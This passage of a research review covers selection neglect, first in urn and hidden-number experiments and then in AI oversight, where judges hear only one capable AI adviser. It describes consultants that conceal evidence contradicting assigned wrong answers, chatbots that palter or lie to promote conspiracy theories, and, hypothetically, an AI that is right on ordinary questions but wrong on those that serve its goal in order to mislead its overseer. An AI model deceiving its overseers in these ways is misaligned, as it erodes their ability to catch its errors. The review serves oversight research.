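The sender saw the urn's colour and all *N* balls, and could show the receiver up to *K* of them. The receiver then gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that the urn was red. As in the earlier game, senders earned more for high answers and receivers for accurate ones. *K* was 1 or 3, and *N* was either equal to *K*, or 10, or 50, giving six versions of the game. Each of the 414 students played 30 rounds of one version, and the results come from the last 15.

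Consider a receiver who sees a single A. If the sender had only one ball, the likelihood ratio is 0.45/0.10, or 4.5, and the correct answer is 82%. If the sender had fifty, even a yellow urn would produce at least one A with probability

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.995.

The A is then almost no evidence, and if every sender shows their best ball, the correct answer is almost exactly 50%. The receivers' average answers were 82% and 64%. They clearly understood that an A means less when it is the best of fifty, as the sceptical-audience view predicts, but their answers didn't fall to 50%.

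They had some excuse, because not every sender tried to mislead them. A minority, whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, showed their best balls when the urn was red but often held them back when it was yellow, even though this cost them money. These senders made an A more informative than it would have been without them. Farina and colleagues therefore compare receivers' answers with the best possible answers given how senders actually behaved. This table shows how many points too high the answers were on average.

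| | *N* = *K* | *N* = 10 | *N* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K* = 1 | 6.6 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| *K* = 3 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 12.1 |

Answers were too high in all six versions, although the evidence is weaker for *K* = 3 and *N* = 10 (p = 0.09). The error can also be measured by comparing receivers who saw equally favourable balls. When senders could show one ball, receivers answered 17 points lower if the sender had fifty balls than if the sender had one, but they should have answered 26 points lower. When senders could show three, receivers answered 28 points lower instead of 43. In both cases they made about two-thirds of the necessary correction.

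Farina and colleagues show that a mixture of two types of people would produce the same pattern of errors. One type adjusts correctly for missing evidence, while the other takes the evidence at face value. So the result doesn't mean that each receiver made two-thirds of the adjustment.

These receivers got even fuller feedback than the ones in Jin and colleagues' game. After each round they saw the urn's colour and every ball the sender had held. Yet they still made errors in the last 15 rounds, probably because the feedback was harder to learn from. In Jin and colleagues' game, a receiver who guesses 2.5 and learns that the secret number was 1 knows that the guess was too high. But if a receiver answers 64% and the urn turns out to be yellow, the answer may have been too high, or it may have been right about the odds and the receiver was unlucky. Most real questions on which people hear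 advocates are more like the urn question.

#### Why selection does more damage than concealment

Receivers misjudged concealed evidence and selected evidence by similar amounts. When senders could have shown every ball but showed none, receivers' answers were 10 points too high with one ball and 15 points too high with three. When senders had more balls than they could show and showed as many as they could, answers were between 5 and 12 points too high.

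But selection was far more common. Senders who could show everything hid about a third of their balls. Senders who had 10 or 50 balls to choose from filled 95% to 100% of their places, because they nearly always had a good ball to show. Receivers in those versions saw selected evidence in almost every round, so selection distorted their answers more overall.

Selection also removes information that scepticism can't recover. Farina and colleagues measure accuracy by the correlation between receivers' answers and the urn's colour. When senders had three places to fill, a perfect reader would have scored 0.73 if the senders had three balls and 0.39 if they had fifty. Real receivers scored 0.59 and 0.15. Most of the decline would have happened even if everyone had reasoned perfectly. An audience that discounts correctly isn't misled on average, but it may still learn very little.

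#### What mandatory disclosure can do

Governments often respond to concealment by making disclosure compulsory. This makes sense for information such as a restaurant's hygiene grade, which most restaurants don't display unless they have to, according to Jin and colleagues. In the urn game, the equivalent rule would force senders to show exactly *K* balls. It would change almost nothing when *N* is large, because senders already show nearly *K* balls and would still choose the best ones.

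Compulsory disclosure would barely improve receivers' answers even where concealment is common. Farina and colleagues simulated the rule for senders with a single ball. The correlation between answers and the truth stayed at 0.32 if receivers kept reading the evidence as before, and rose to 0.34 if the rule made their average answers correct. The gain is small partly because the rule also removes a useful signal. A deception-averse sender who draws an A from a yellow urn may choose not to show it, but would have to under the rule.

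A rule against selection would be hard to enforce, so a more practical remedy is to allow more evidence, for example by asking a job applicant for two references instead of one. In the theory, raising *K* always makes communication more informative. It helped a lot in the experiment when senders had 10 balls, but made no clear difference when they had 50, where three places are still very few.

### Audiences that already know the other side

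Psychologists who study persuasion have tested audiences who, unlike the participants in these urn games, had opinions about the subject. They compared messages that give one side with messages that also mention the other. The best-known experiment is in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949) by Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield. Early in 1945, the US Army wanted its soldiers to expect a long war against Japan after Germany's defeat. Some soldiers heard a radio programme that gave only the reasons to expect a long war, while others heard a version that also covered reasons to expect a short one.

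The two programmes were about equally persuasive overall, but the one-sided version did better with soldiers who already expected a long war, and the two-sided version did better with those who had expected a short one. Soldiers who had finished high school also responded better to the two-sided version. This suggests that people discount a one-sided message when they can supply the missing arguments themselves. The result is weaker evidence about people who can't, like Brenner and colleagues' one-sided readers.

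Later research makes the penalty for one-sidedness look small. O'Keefe's *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999), a meta-analysis of this literature, found that messages raising and rebutting opposing arguments were, on average, slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages raising them without a rebuttal were slightly less persuasive. If audiences assumed the worst about whatever a speaker left out, speakers who admitted the opposing points without rebutting them should have done at least as well as those who ignored them.

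These studies measure how far opinions moved, usually without a correct answer to compare them with. They can therefore show that some audiences discount one-sided messages, but not whether those audiences discount them enough.

### Where the two views part

Neither view fits the experiments completely. People allow for missing evidence rather than taking what they see at face value, and they allow for more of it when they know that the speaker had more to choose from. But in the games where researchers measured the shortfall, the average adjustment was typically about 60% to 67% of what it should have been. The resulting errors are roughly similar in size to those in the jury experiments. Farina and colleagues' receivers gave estimates that were 5 to 12 points too high out of 100. When the jury experiments' forecasts are converted to percentages, those of people who read one side of a legal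 case were 5 or 9 points away from those of people who read both, depending on the side. The scales measure different things, so this is only a rough comparison.

More importantly, unravelling applies only to facts that the speaker could have used to help himself. The father's silence about his evenings at home is informative because he would have mentioned a high number, but his silence about the mother's strengths is not, because he would leave them out whether they were great or small. Thornton's lawyer would also have left out the store's best arguments however good they were. The listener has to estimate the strength of arguments that nobody has presented, and being suspicious of the speaker doesn't show how strong they are. Economists have also studied speakers with opposed interests, who can each present what the other leaves out, but that is a different remedy from scepticism.

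The sceptical-audience view is therefore most convincing where everyone knows what the speaker could have shown, as with a missing hygiene grade, and where people soon find out whether they guessed correctly. It is much less reassuring when an advocate selects from a large pool of evidence, the audience doesn't know how large, and the truth comes out late or never. Even Farina and colleagues' receivers, who knew the size of the pool and got feedback after every round, trusted what they saw too much.

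## Whether the missing evidence is forgotten or miscalculated

The receivers in Farina and colleagues' urn game might have gone wrong because they forgot about the missing balls when they answered, or because they remembered them but corrected for them wrongly. A reminder that evidence is missing should help people who have forgotten it a lot, but it should do very little for people who have it in mind and can't work out how much it should count.

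Enke (2020) tried to separate these explanations in *What You See Is All There Is*. The title is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's phrase for the habit of judging from the information in front of us as if no other information existed.

### Six numbers, two of them hidden

Participants had to estimate the average of six numbers, which a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. The computer showed the participant one of the six, and the participant guessed whether the average was above or below 100. It then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there were fewer than three of these, it added numbers from the other side to reach three. The participant then estimated the average, and earned more for a closer estimate.

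The instructions explained the rule, and participants couldn't start until they had correctly answered questions about it, such as which numbers the computer would always show after a guess above 100.

In the first task, participants saw a 130, and those who guessed "above" then saw 130, 150 and 70. The 70 shows that the computer had run out of high numbers, so both hidden numbers must be low. Low numbers (50, 70 and 90) average 70, which makes the best estimate

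(130 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 103.3.

The plain average of the four visible numbers is 120. The median answer was 110.

A control group did the same tasks, except that the computer filled in each hidden number as 70 if it was low and 130 if it was high. These participants had the same information, but all of it was on the screen. Their median answer was 103. So people could average six numbers, but made errors when they had to supply two of them themselves.

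To compare tasks, Enke uses a neglect parameter, *χ*:

*χ* = (answer − correct answer) / (average of the visible numbers − correct answer).

Neglect is 0 for someone who corrects fully and 1 for someone who doesn't correct at all. An answer of 110 in the first task gives 6.7/16.7, or 0.4. Over all eight tasks, neglect was between 0.4 and 0.6 higher than in the control group, depending on the statistical method.

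#### Half a correction, or half the people?

As with Farina and colleagues' receivers, the average could hide a mixture of people who correct fully and people who don't correct at all. To find out, Enke assigned each participant the value of *χ* that fitted the largest number of their answers. Across three versions of the task, with 224 participants, 60% had a value of 0 or 1. Of the 150 people who did not correct fully or almost fully, 51 made no correction at all. Among the participants who answered consistently enough to have a stable approach, 87% had a value of 0 or 1.

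Forgetting would produce this pattern, because people who forget the hidden numbers will average only what is on the screen, while people who remember them can easily put in a 70. The arithmetic doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since almost 80% of participants answered correctly when Enke asked them directly for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100 or all below it.

The split is probably less sharp than it looks, though. About 69% of answers were multiples of ten, and in four of the eight tasks the correct answer and the plain average are neighbouring multiples of ten, such as 90 and 100. In those tasks, someone who aimed for halfway between the two and then rounded to the nearest ten would have given one or the other. Nearly half of the participants also had no stable approach, even though three matching answers out of eight were enough to count as one. These people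 neglected the hidden numbers too, by a median of 0.40, but the amount varied from task to task.

### Taking the explanations apart

Enke then changed the task in ways that should matter under one explanation and not under the other.

If people go wrong because selection is confusing, they should answer correctly when there is no selection. In a version called Random, the computer showed participants four of eight numbers, chosen by chance. The four hidden numbers should average 100, whatever the participant guessed. Someone who sees 130, 130, 150 and 70 should therefore answer 110, halfway between the visible average of 120 and the expected hidden average of 100. But many participants again just averaged the numbers they saw, and the pattern of neglect was statistically indistinguishable from that in the original version.

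Enke concludes that the hidden numbers never came to mind. But a participant could also have thought about them, expected them to look like the visible ones, and arrived at the same 120. This reasoning would be sensible with an opinion poll, where the people polled are the best guide to everyone else. It was a mistake here only because participants already knew which numbers the computer was drawing from. Psychologists call someone who reasons like this a "naive intuitive statistician". On this account, people are fairly good at summarising a sample but wrongly assume that it is a fair picture of the whole. Enke treats this as much the same thing as forgetting, but the two differ in how people should respond to a reminder, which would be new information only to someone who had forgotten.

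#### Awkward numbers

Two further versions varied how easy the visible numbers were to work with, but kept the hidden ones equally easy to fill in. In both, every number below 100 was a 70, so a participant who had guessed "above" knew exactly what was missing. The high numbers were all 130 in the Simple version, and 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150 in the Complex version. In one task, participants saw 130 four times in the Simple version and 150, 104, 148 and 114 in the Complex version. Including the two hidden 70s, the correct averages were 110 and 109.3.

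Average neglect was 0.13 in the Simple version and about 0.4 in the Complex one, although people spent longer on the Complex tasks. It was 0.22 in a third version, Few, which kept the awkward numbers but had two draws instead of six, so participants often saw a single number, such as 150, and had to average it with a 70.

Enke thinks that people who are busy with a calculation have less attention for what is not on the screen. This is plausible, but the Complex version also made the correct calculation more laborious, so a participant might have known about the two 70s and left them out to save effort. The results fit both forgetting and this kind of shortcut.

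#### The reminder

The most direct test was the Nudge version, which added a one-line hint to the instructions and the answer screen to pay attention to the numbers the computer was not showing. The hint gave no new information and no help with the calculation. Average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30, and the median from 0.50 to 0.10.

This is hard to explain if everybody already had the hidden numbers in mind. It also counts against the idea that people thought about the hidden numbers and expected them to resemble the visible ones, unless the hint made them think again about the rule. But some neglect remained, and Enke accepts that some participants probably also struggled with the logic of selection.

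Feedback helped less than the hint. One group did six practice tasks and learned the true average after each pair, along with what their answer would have earned. On the same eight tasks that everyone else did, they then neglected the hidden numbers just as much. Feedback had almost removed the error in Jin and colleagues' game, but here, as in Farina and colleagues' game, luck made feedback hard to learn from. In the first task the hidden numbers were both 50, so the true average was 96.7, and even a participant who reasoned perfectly would have missed it by almost seven. Feedback can even seem to support a mistaken belief, as González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions*. Where the police look for crime affects what crime they find, which can mislead officers who ignore this effect.

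### Where reminders failed

If people underweighted missing evidence only because they forgot about it, a reminder should help in other tasks too. *Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023) tried something similar with investment choices, and it made no difference.

In their game, a project succeeds if three ten-sided dice add up to at least 22. An investor sees one of the dice and decides whether to pay €1 for a chance of winning €3.40. If the die shows 8, the chance of success is 28%, just short of the 29% needed to break even, so only a 9 or a 10 justifies investing. Participants also saw how earlier projects had turned out, but only those in which other people had invested. Those people had each seen a different die, and had mostly invested when it was high. As a result, the recorded projects that showed an 8 had succeeded about half the time, which made investing on an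 8 seem worthwhile.

Participants knew how the dice worked and could have ignored the record. In the last five rounds of the laboratory version, which had 192 participants, those who saw only the projects that others had chosen were willing to invest at 36% of the possible dice values, compared with 28% for those who saw the results of every project. Replacing one member of each group with a computer that could see all three dice, and so chose only winning projects, raised the first figure to 42%, because the computer's better choices made the record more misleading.

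A second experiment, run online, measured how far each person's choices reflected the true chances or the inflated ones. Barron and colleagues' index assigns 1 to full correction, whereas Enke's assigns 1 to full neglect. On Enke's scale, average neglect was 1.09 with three dice and 0.73 in an easier version with two. Simplifying the task reduced neglect, as it had for Enke. But leading questions meant to walk participants through the logic before they chose left neglect at 1.11. A table showing how many projects earlier investors had taken up at each dice value did no better, at 1.02.

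The two results are easier to reconcile if correcting for missing evidence takes two steps: noticing that it is missing, then working out what it would have shown. In Enke's task the second step is trivial, so most people reach the answer once a hint prompts them to notice what is missing. An investor who notices that the failures are missing from the record still has to work out how often two unseen dice will add up to 14 or more.

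The failure of the leading questions is weaker evidence than it seems. In the three-dice game, people who saw no record were just as willing to invest as people who saw one (43% of dice values compared with 40%). They overrated their chances even without selected evidence, so someone who ignored the record because of the questions might still have invested too much. The record had a clearer effect in a version where projects needed a total of only 17. There, people with a record invested at 60% of dice values and people without one at 51%, but Barron and colleagues did not try the leading questions in that version.

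### Knowing the rule and knowing only that there is one

López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, found a case in which people made no systematic error. Each participant had an urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls, putting each one back before drawing the next. It showed the participant every red ball and each blue ball with a probability of 10%. The participant then guessed how many red balls the urn held.

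Suppose the urn has 40 red balls. After ten rounds the computer has drawn about 20 red balls and 30 blue ones, and has shown all the red and about three of the blue. The visible balls are 87% red, which suggests an urn with 60 red balls. A participant who knows the rule can divide 20 by the 50 balls drawn and get the right answer, 40%.

Three groups of 62 students played the game with different instructions.

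| What participants knew | Average guess in the last round | Guesses of 60, all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 36.6 | 31% |
| That some of the five balls might not appear | 51.0 | 53% |
| Nothing about hidden balls | 49.8 | 57% |
| *Correct on average* | *36.7* | *33%* |

People who knew the rule were right on average. This contradicts Enke, whose participants also knew the rule and often ignored it. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that their own task was easier because it requires one division, while Enke's requires averaging six numbers, some of them unseen. Their participants could also get the answer by dividing the number of red balls by the number drawn, without thinking about the hidden blue ones. So the experiment shows that people can account for selection when the rule gives them a simple calculation, but not that they think of missing evidence unprompted.

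The middle row matters more for anyone listening to an advocate. These participants knew that they were not seeing everything, but their guesses were not statistically significantly better than those of people who had no idea. López-Pérez and colleagues think that people in this position may suspect a bias, but find it too hard to reason about a rule they don't know, and so treat the sample as if it were fair. If so, they remember that evidence is missing but set it aside because they can't work out how to adjust for it. The experiment can't confirm this, since people who had forgotten the warning would have made the same guesses.

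These students also had a harder problem than the father's listener in the custody case, who knows which way the evidence leans. They didn't know whether the computer was holding back red balls or blue ones, so treating the sample as fair was a reasonable way to start. It became less reasonable as the rounds went on, because many of them saw samples that were almost entirely red and knew that no urn was more than 60% red. Yet their guesses got worse over time.

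### Why people feel sure

Forgetting and miscalculation both explain why estimates are wrong, but they don't by themselves explain why people who read one side of Brenner and colleagues' legal cases were slightly more confident than people who read both. Someone who has forgotten the other side might feel as sure as a fully informed person, but has no obvious reason to feel surer.

Brenner and colleagues' own explanation competes with both of these. They propose that confidence depends on how consistent the available information is. If they are right, people can be fully aware that evidence is missing and still feel just as sure, because an argument they haven't heard can't conflict with the ones they have. A reminder might then improve their estimate without changing their confidence, which would fall only if they encountered specific evidence that conflicted with what they had already heard.

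The urn experiment offers some support. López-Pérez and colleagues asked participants after every guess how likely it was to be right. Those who had only a warning were as confident as those who knew the exact rule, and no less confident than those who had no warning. Confidence also tended to rise from round to round in all three groups, even as the visible samples became less consistent with fair sampling. So knowing that evidence was missing did not make people cautious. But nobody varied how well the visible evidence fitted together, as a proper test would require, and forgetting the missing evidence would produce the same result.

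The naive intuitive statistician could be overconfident for a simpler reason. An advocate's selection makes the visible items more alike than the full set, so a person who assumes that all the items vary as little as the visible ones will give too narrow a range, whether or not the visible items make a good story. In Enke's first task, the visible numbers above 100 are 130, 130 and 150, and a person who looked only at those would think the numbers varied very little.

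Other people's disagreement doesn't seem to reduce this confidence much. In an earlier version of the experiment, Enke showed participants the estimates of two others who had seen the same selected numbers, then gave participants a chance to revise their own estimates. Most didn't change them.

### From numbers to arguments

In all of these tasks, unlike in real disputes, the missing evidence has a value that participants know or could calculate. Participants who remember the hidden draws in Enke's task can write down 70 for each. In the Thornton case, a reader who remembers that the drugstore has its own side must still think of its arguments and judge how persuasive a competent lawyer could make them. Enke made the correction easy on purpose and expects it to be much harder outside the laboratory. The hint's large effect is therefore probably close to the most that a reminder alone can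 achieve.

The missing side should come to mind more readily in a courtroom than in Enke's task, even if its weight is harder to judge. People can easily overlook the computer's hidden draws, but the presence of a plaintiff's lawyer makes it almost obvious that there is a defendant. People also know things about employers, unions and divorced parents that can suggest what the other side would say. The soldiers in Hovland and colleagues' study seem to have used such knowledge against the one-sided radio programme.

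The jury forecasts fit that description. The one-sided readers must have known there was another side, since the experimenters mentioned it with every case. They could still have failed to think about it, just as Enke's participants knew the rule and overlooked the hidden numbers. Telling readers what jurors had read is also a weaker prompt than instructing them to consider the missing arguments, which is closer to what Brenner and colleagues tried in their fourth experiment. But given the repeated reminders, forgetting is unlikely to explain all of the readers' bias toward the side they had read. Some probably did think of the store's contract and found it a weak defence because nobody was there to argue it well.

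## What happens when an overseer hears only one capable AI

The students who read one side of the Thornton case could draw on what they already knew about shops, unions and lawyers. An overseer often has less knowledge to draw on. If an AI has read a company's accounts for the past ten years and argues that they are in order, someone who hasn't read them will struggle to think of arguments that they aren't.

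One-sided evidence could therefore mislead people more when it comes from a capable AI. Such an AI can find more true facts that favour its answer and better judge which of them will persuade. It may also be the only party able to supply the other side. Researchers have tested whether a larger supply of claims and better selection make an AI more persuasive, although the AIs in those tests could also say false things. Researchers can still only infer what happens when nobody else can supply the other side, because they have only imitated that situation by hiding information from a judge while knowing the right answer themselves.

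### More claims, and better-chosen ones

The evidence on how the number of claims affects persuasion comes mainly from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for assigned positions with nearly 77,000 British adults. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling, moral appeals and the other strategies all did worse than facts. Across strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

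An automated check that agreed closely with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from falsehoods, because conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the total number of claims. They also told one model to make things up, and it was no more persuasive. That test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

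In the same experiments, a model wrote at least 12 versions of each reply, and a second model, trained to predict how people's opinions would change, picked one. Selecting replies this way made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points.

Expert humans can't match this supply of claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the debaters made about three. When the experimenters limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had since received coaching. Those debaters made four or five claims, so the number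 of claims can't fully explain how persuasive each side was.

The AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among people who knew more (5.4 points). This may be because people who knew less had fewer counterarguments of their own, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

These results show that people change their political opinions more when they hear more claims. They don't show whether people change their opinions too much, because political questions have no agreed right answer. Researchers need questions with known answers to see whether an overseer is misled.

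### Judges who cannot read the story

The best-known experiments of this kind are from 2024 and used AI models that are now far out of date. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. Each question had one right answer and one plausible wrong one. In the consultancy version, an AI consultant that had read the story spent three rounds arguing for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. The consultant could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. Between rounds, either the judge or another AI could question the consultant.

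Human judges chose the right answer 78% of the time, and AI judges 54%. Without any adviser, they managed 60% and 48%. So even an adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time helped the human judges. (They did better still, at 88%, when two AIs argued against each other.)

These percentages also show how well the judges could tell good advice from bad. Write *a* for the chance that a judge accepts the adviser's answer when it is right, and *b* for the chance when it is wrong. If each happens half the time, the judge's accuracy is

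½*a* + ½(1 − *b*),

so *a* − *b* equals twice the accuracy minus 1. The human judges accepted right answers 56 percentage points more often than wrong ones. For the AI judges, the difference was only 8 points.

Khan and colleagues then made the adviser more persuasive by having it write several versions of each argument and using another model to choose the most convincing. The AI judge became less accurate as the number of versions increased, because advisers defending wrong answers improved more than advisers defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' training had already made them good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. A smaller comparison with human judges fits this pattern. Their accuracy depended less on whether the adviser was right or wrong when the advisers were two weaker models.

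A majority vote among several verdicts from the AI judge didn't help either, and slightly lowered accuracy. A vote should have removed many of the judge's errors if they were random, so the judge seems to have made the same mistake repeatedly.

### Was it omission, or something else?

The human judges' mistakes show the effect of missing evidence more directly. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind every wrong verdict. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. Such advisers often quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that disproved it. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but when none appeared, they couldn't tell whether the adviser was hiding it or there was none. The judge trusted an adviser who had offered no plausible evidence in only 14% of the wrong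 verdicts.

However, besides leaving things out, the advisers could misdescribe the story or put a false interpretation on a genuine quotation. To see how much this mattered, Khan and colleagues ran a version in which advisers could only quote the story, without adding any argument. The AI judge became much more accurate, so in this task advisers misled it less when they could only select quotations than when they could also interpret them.

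That result is reassuring, but it may depend on how much evidence the adviser can choose from. The stories are roughly 5,000 words long, and few passages in them will support a wrong answer. An adviser who could quote from the whole medical literature could probably find several supporting studies for almost any treatment. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to questions with much more evidence.

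#### A chatbot under orders to tell the truth

A later experiment comes closer to testing omission in an ordinary conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so when the chatbot made people more inclined to believe one, it was nearly always misleading them.

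In one study, researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o with its normal safeguards and allowed it to lie. In another, researchers told the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows how far the model moved people towards its assigned side on a 100-point scale.

| | Permission to lie | Told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for the theory | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Arguing against the theory | 12.9 | 11.0 |
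| False claims when arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |

The accuracy rule removed more than half of the chatbot's power to promote conspiracy theories and hardly affected its power to debunk them. Some of that drop occurred because the chatbot failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and people's belief in the theory then fell by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the effect it had when it was allowed to lie. This figure may overstate how well true facts can promote conspiracy theories, since the chatbot was perhaps more willing to argue for theories with some real evidence behind them.

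Costello and colleagues think the chatbot was paltering, by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out their context. But it still made roughly seven false claims in every ten conversations, since it made about 12 relevant factual claims per conversation and 5.9% of them were false. Even the most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief by 5.1 points, which suggests that false claims weren't needed to persuade people.

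In the studies without the accuracy rule, participants rated the chatbot as equally unbiased whichever side it argued. Like the readers in Gehlbach and colleagues' study, they probably didn't realize that someone had chosen which side they would hear. If they thought the chatbot was giving its honest opinion, they could reasonably treat that opinion as evidence. But an overseer who knows that an adviser's side was assigned should give no weight to the fact that it argues for that side.

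This experiment shows that mostly accurate one-sided arguments can mislead people, but not how much the missing side would have changed their minds, because no group heard accurate arguments for both sides.

### Letting the adviser choose its answer

Outside experiments, an AI usually argues for the answer it has picked as correct, rather than being assigned the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed studying this arrangement, known as open consultancy.

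*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested it with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the adviser and mostly weaker AI models as judges. The adviser chose the right answer for 88% of questions about texts hidden from the judge, 84% of questions on general knowledge, mathematics and logic that the judge could see in full, and 71% of questions about images.

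The judges found the adviser about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong, so they scored highly when it was right and badly when it was wrong. For example, a judge who agrees with the adviser 90% of the time either way is right 90% of the time when the adviser is right, but only 10% of the time when it is wrong.

When the adviser chose the wrong answer itself, judges did even worse than when it had been assigned one. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is because an AI makes its own mistakes on harder questions, where a weaker judge is also least able to catch them. Assigned wrong answers are often to easy questions, where the judge has a better chance of noticing the problem.

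These advisers could also say false things, and for most tasks the judge had no tool for checking their quotations. The results show that weak judges failed to notice a stronger model's mistakes, but they don't show how many of those failures came from what the adviser left out. Kenton and colleagues also built the open version from their existing transcripts, keeping those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly, so the adviser had still been told which side to defend.

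#### When accepting everything is the best policy

Kenton and colleagues concede that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline for judging other methods, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. An overseer who believes everything this adviser says will be right 50% of the time, but will do very well with an adviser that is usually right.

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 two-choice questions and gets 900 right. The table compares an overseer who accepts every answer with three who reject some.

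| Overseer | Errors caught | Right answers wrongly rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Catches half the errors, rejects 10% of right answers | 50 | 90 | 86% |
| Catches half the errors, rejects 5% of right answers | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| Catches 80% of errors, rejects 5% of right answers | 80 | 45 | 93.5% |

An overseer who can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones should accept them all. Even an overseer with some skill may do worse by judging each answer than by accepting every one, because for each error to catch there are nine right answers to reject by mistake. Khan and colleagues' human judges accepted right answers 56 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Judges with the same gap who oversaw this AI would do better than accepting everything only if they accepted more than 93% of its right answers.

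So an overseer who trusts a single AI isn't necessarily biased. But the overseer who accepts everything catches none of the 100 errors and so adds nothing. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do. The overseer in the second row catches 50 errors and wrongly rejects 90 right answers. That is still the better policy if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This is almost certainly true when the AI is checking the safety of a chemical plant, but may not be when it is approving loans.

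Blind acceptance is also bad for training an AI, because developers can use a judge's approval as a reward, and a judge who is equally convinced by right and wrong answers will reward both. Kenton and colleagues warn that this could reinforce the adviser's mistakes. A 90% accuracy record also wouldn't rule out an AI that was trying to mislead its overseer, since it could be right on 900 ordinary questions and wrong on the 100 that mattered most to its goal. None of these experiments tested an AI like that.

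### Finding out whether the adviser is right

Deferring to an AI makes sense only if the overseer knows it is usually right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn from experience how reliable an AI is. Participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI. In some groups the AI always argued for the right answer, and in others always for the wrong one.

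People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on the always-right AI 67% of the time and the always-wrong AI 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one, so talking to the AI hadn't taught them which kind they had. Most people trusted the AI at first and became more sceptical only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

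Feedback made a similar difference in Jin and colleagues' number game. An overseer of a capable AI will often get no such feedback, or get it years later. But Jones and colleagues didn't test an AI that argued for wrong answers using only true facts, so their work provides little evidence about omission.

### When the overseer is also an AI

Developers increasingly use AI models to judge other models' output, because people can't read all of it. It is still unclear whether these AI judges account for missing evidence better than people do.

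Models can find it hard even to notice a gap. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could detect what someone had removed from a document. They did poorly, and did worse when less was missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder helped a great deal, much as Enke's one-line hint helped people to remember the hidden numbers, but an adviser who leaves out a fact doesn't mark the gap. Today's models may do better than those tested.

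A true statement that a record is missing can also mislead a judge. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested AI judges on spotting outdated documents when they could see both the old and new versions. Some judges also saw a register that had failed to link the two. These judges caught fewer outdated documents, even when the register contained only the true statement that it had no record of a replacement. They seem to have treated the missing entry as evidence that no replacement existed.

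A judge who sees the other side may also fail to give it enough weight. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), AI judges faced claims with substantial evidence on both sides. They could have declared the evidence mixed, but sometimes ruled for one side. In most of those cases, the judge had just written out the opposing evidence.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested a different situation and got a result that looks more favourable. Models became slightly more confident when they received accurate but incomplete evidence for a right answer, which is a sensible response to a partial hint. The result doesn't show what a model would do if an advocate had chosen which evidence to give it.

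None of these experiments repeats Farina and colleagues' urn game with AI judges. A current model could probably do the calculation if someone described the rule. It is harder to know whether it would do it without being asked while reading a persuasive report, when nobody has told it the rule or the size of the pool.

### Taking the choice away from the adviser

An overseer with only one adviser can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing which evidence to look at. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes that the overseer should ignore how convincing the AI's argument is and count only the checks its claim has passed. For example, an AI might claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the organizer asks for reasons, the AI can point to the sessions that work, but it can't influence which requirements the organizer picks at random to compare with the records. If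 the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, checking ten at random will find the conflict half the time, however persuasive the AI is.

This works because the organizer has a complete list of what could be wrong. The overseer of the company accounts can do something similar by picking invoices at random. But no such list exists for whether Thornton's arrest was justified, or which of two treatments is better, and if the AI draws one up, it can leave things off the list too.

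## The view that a reminder to consider the other side is enough

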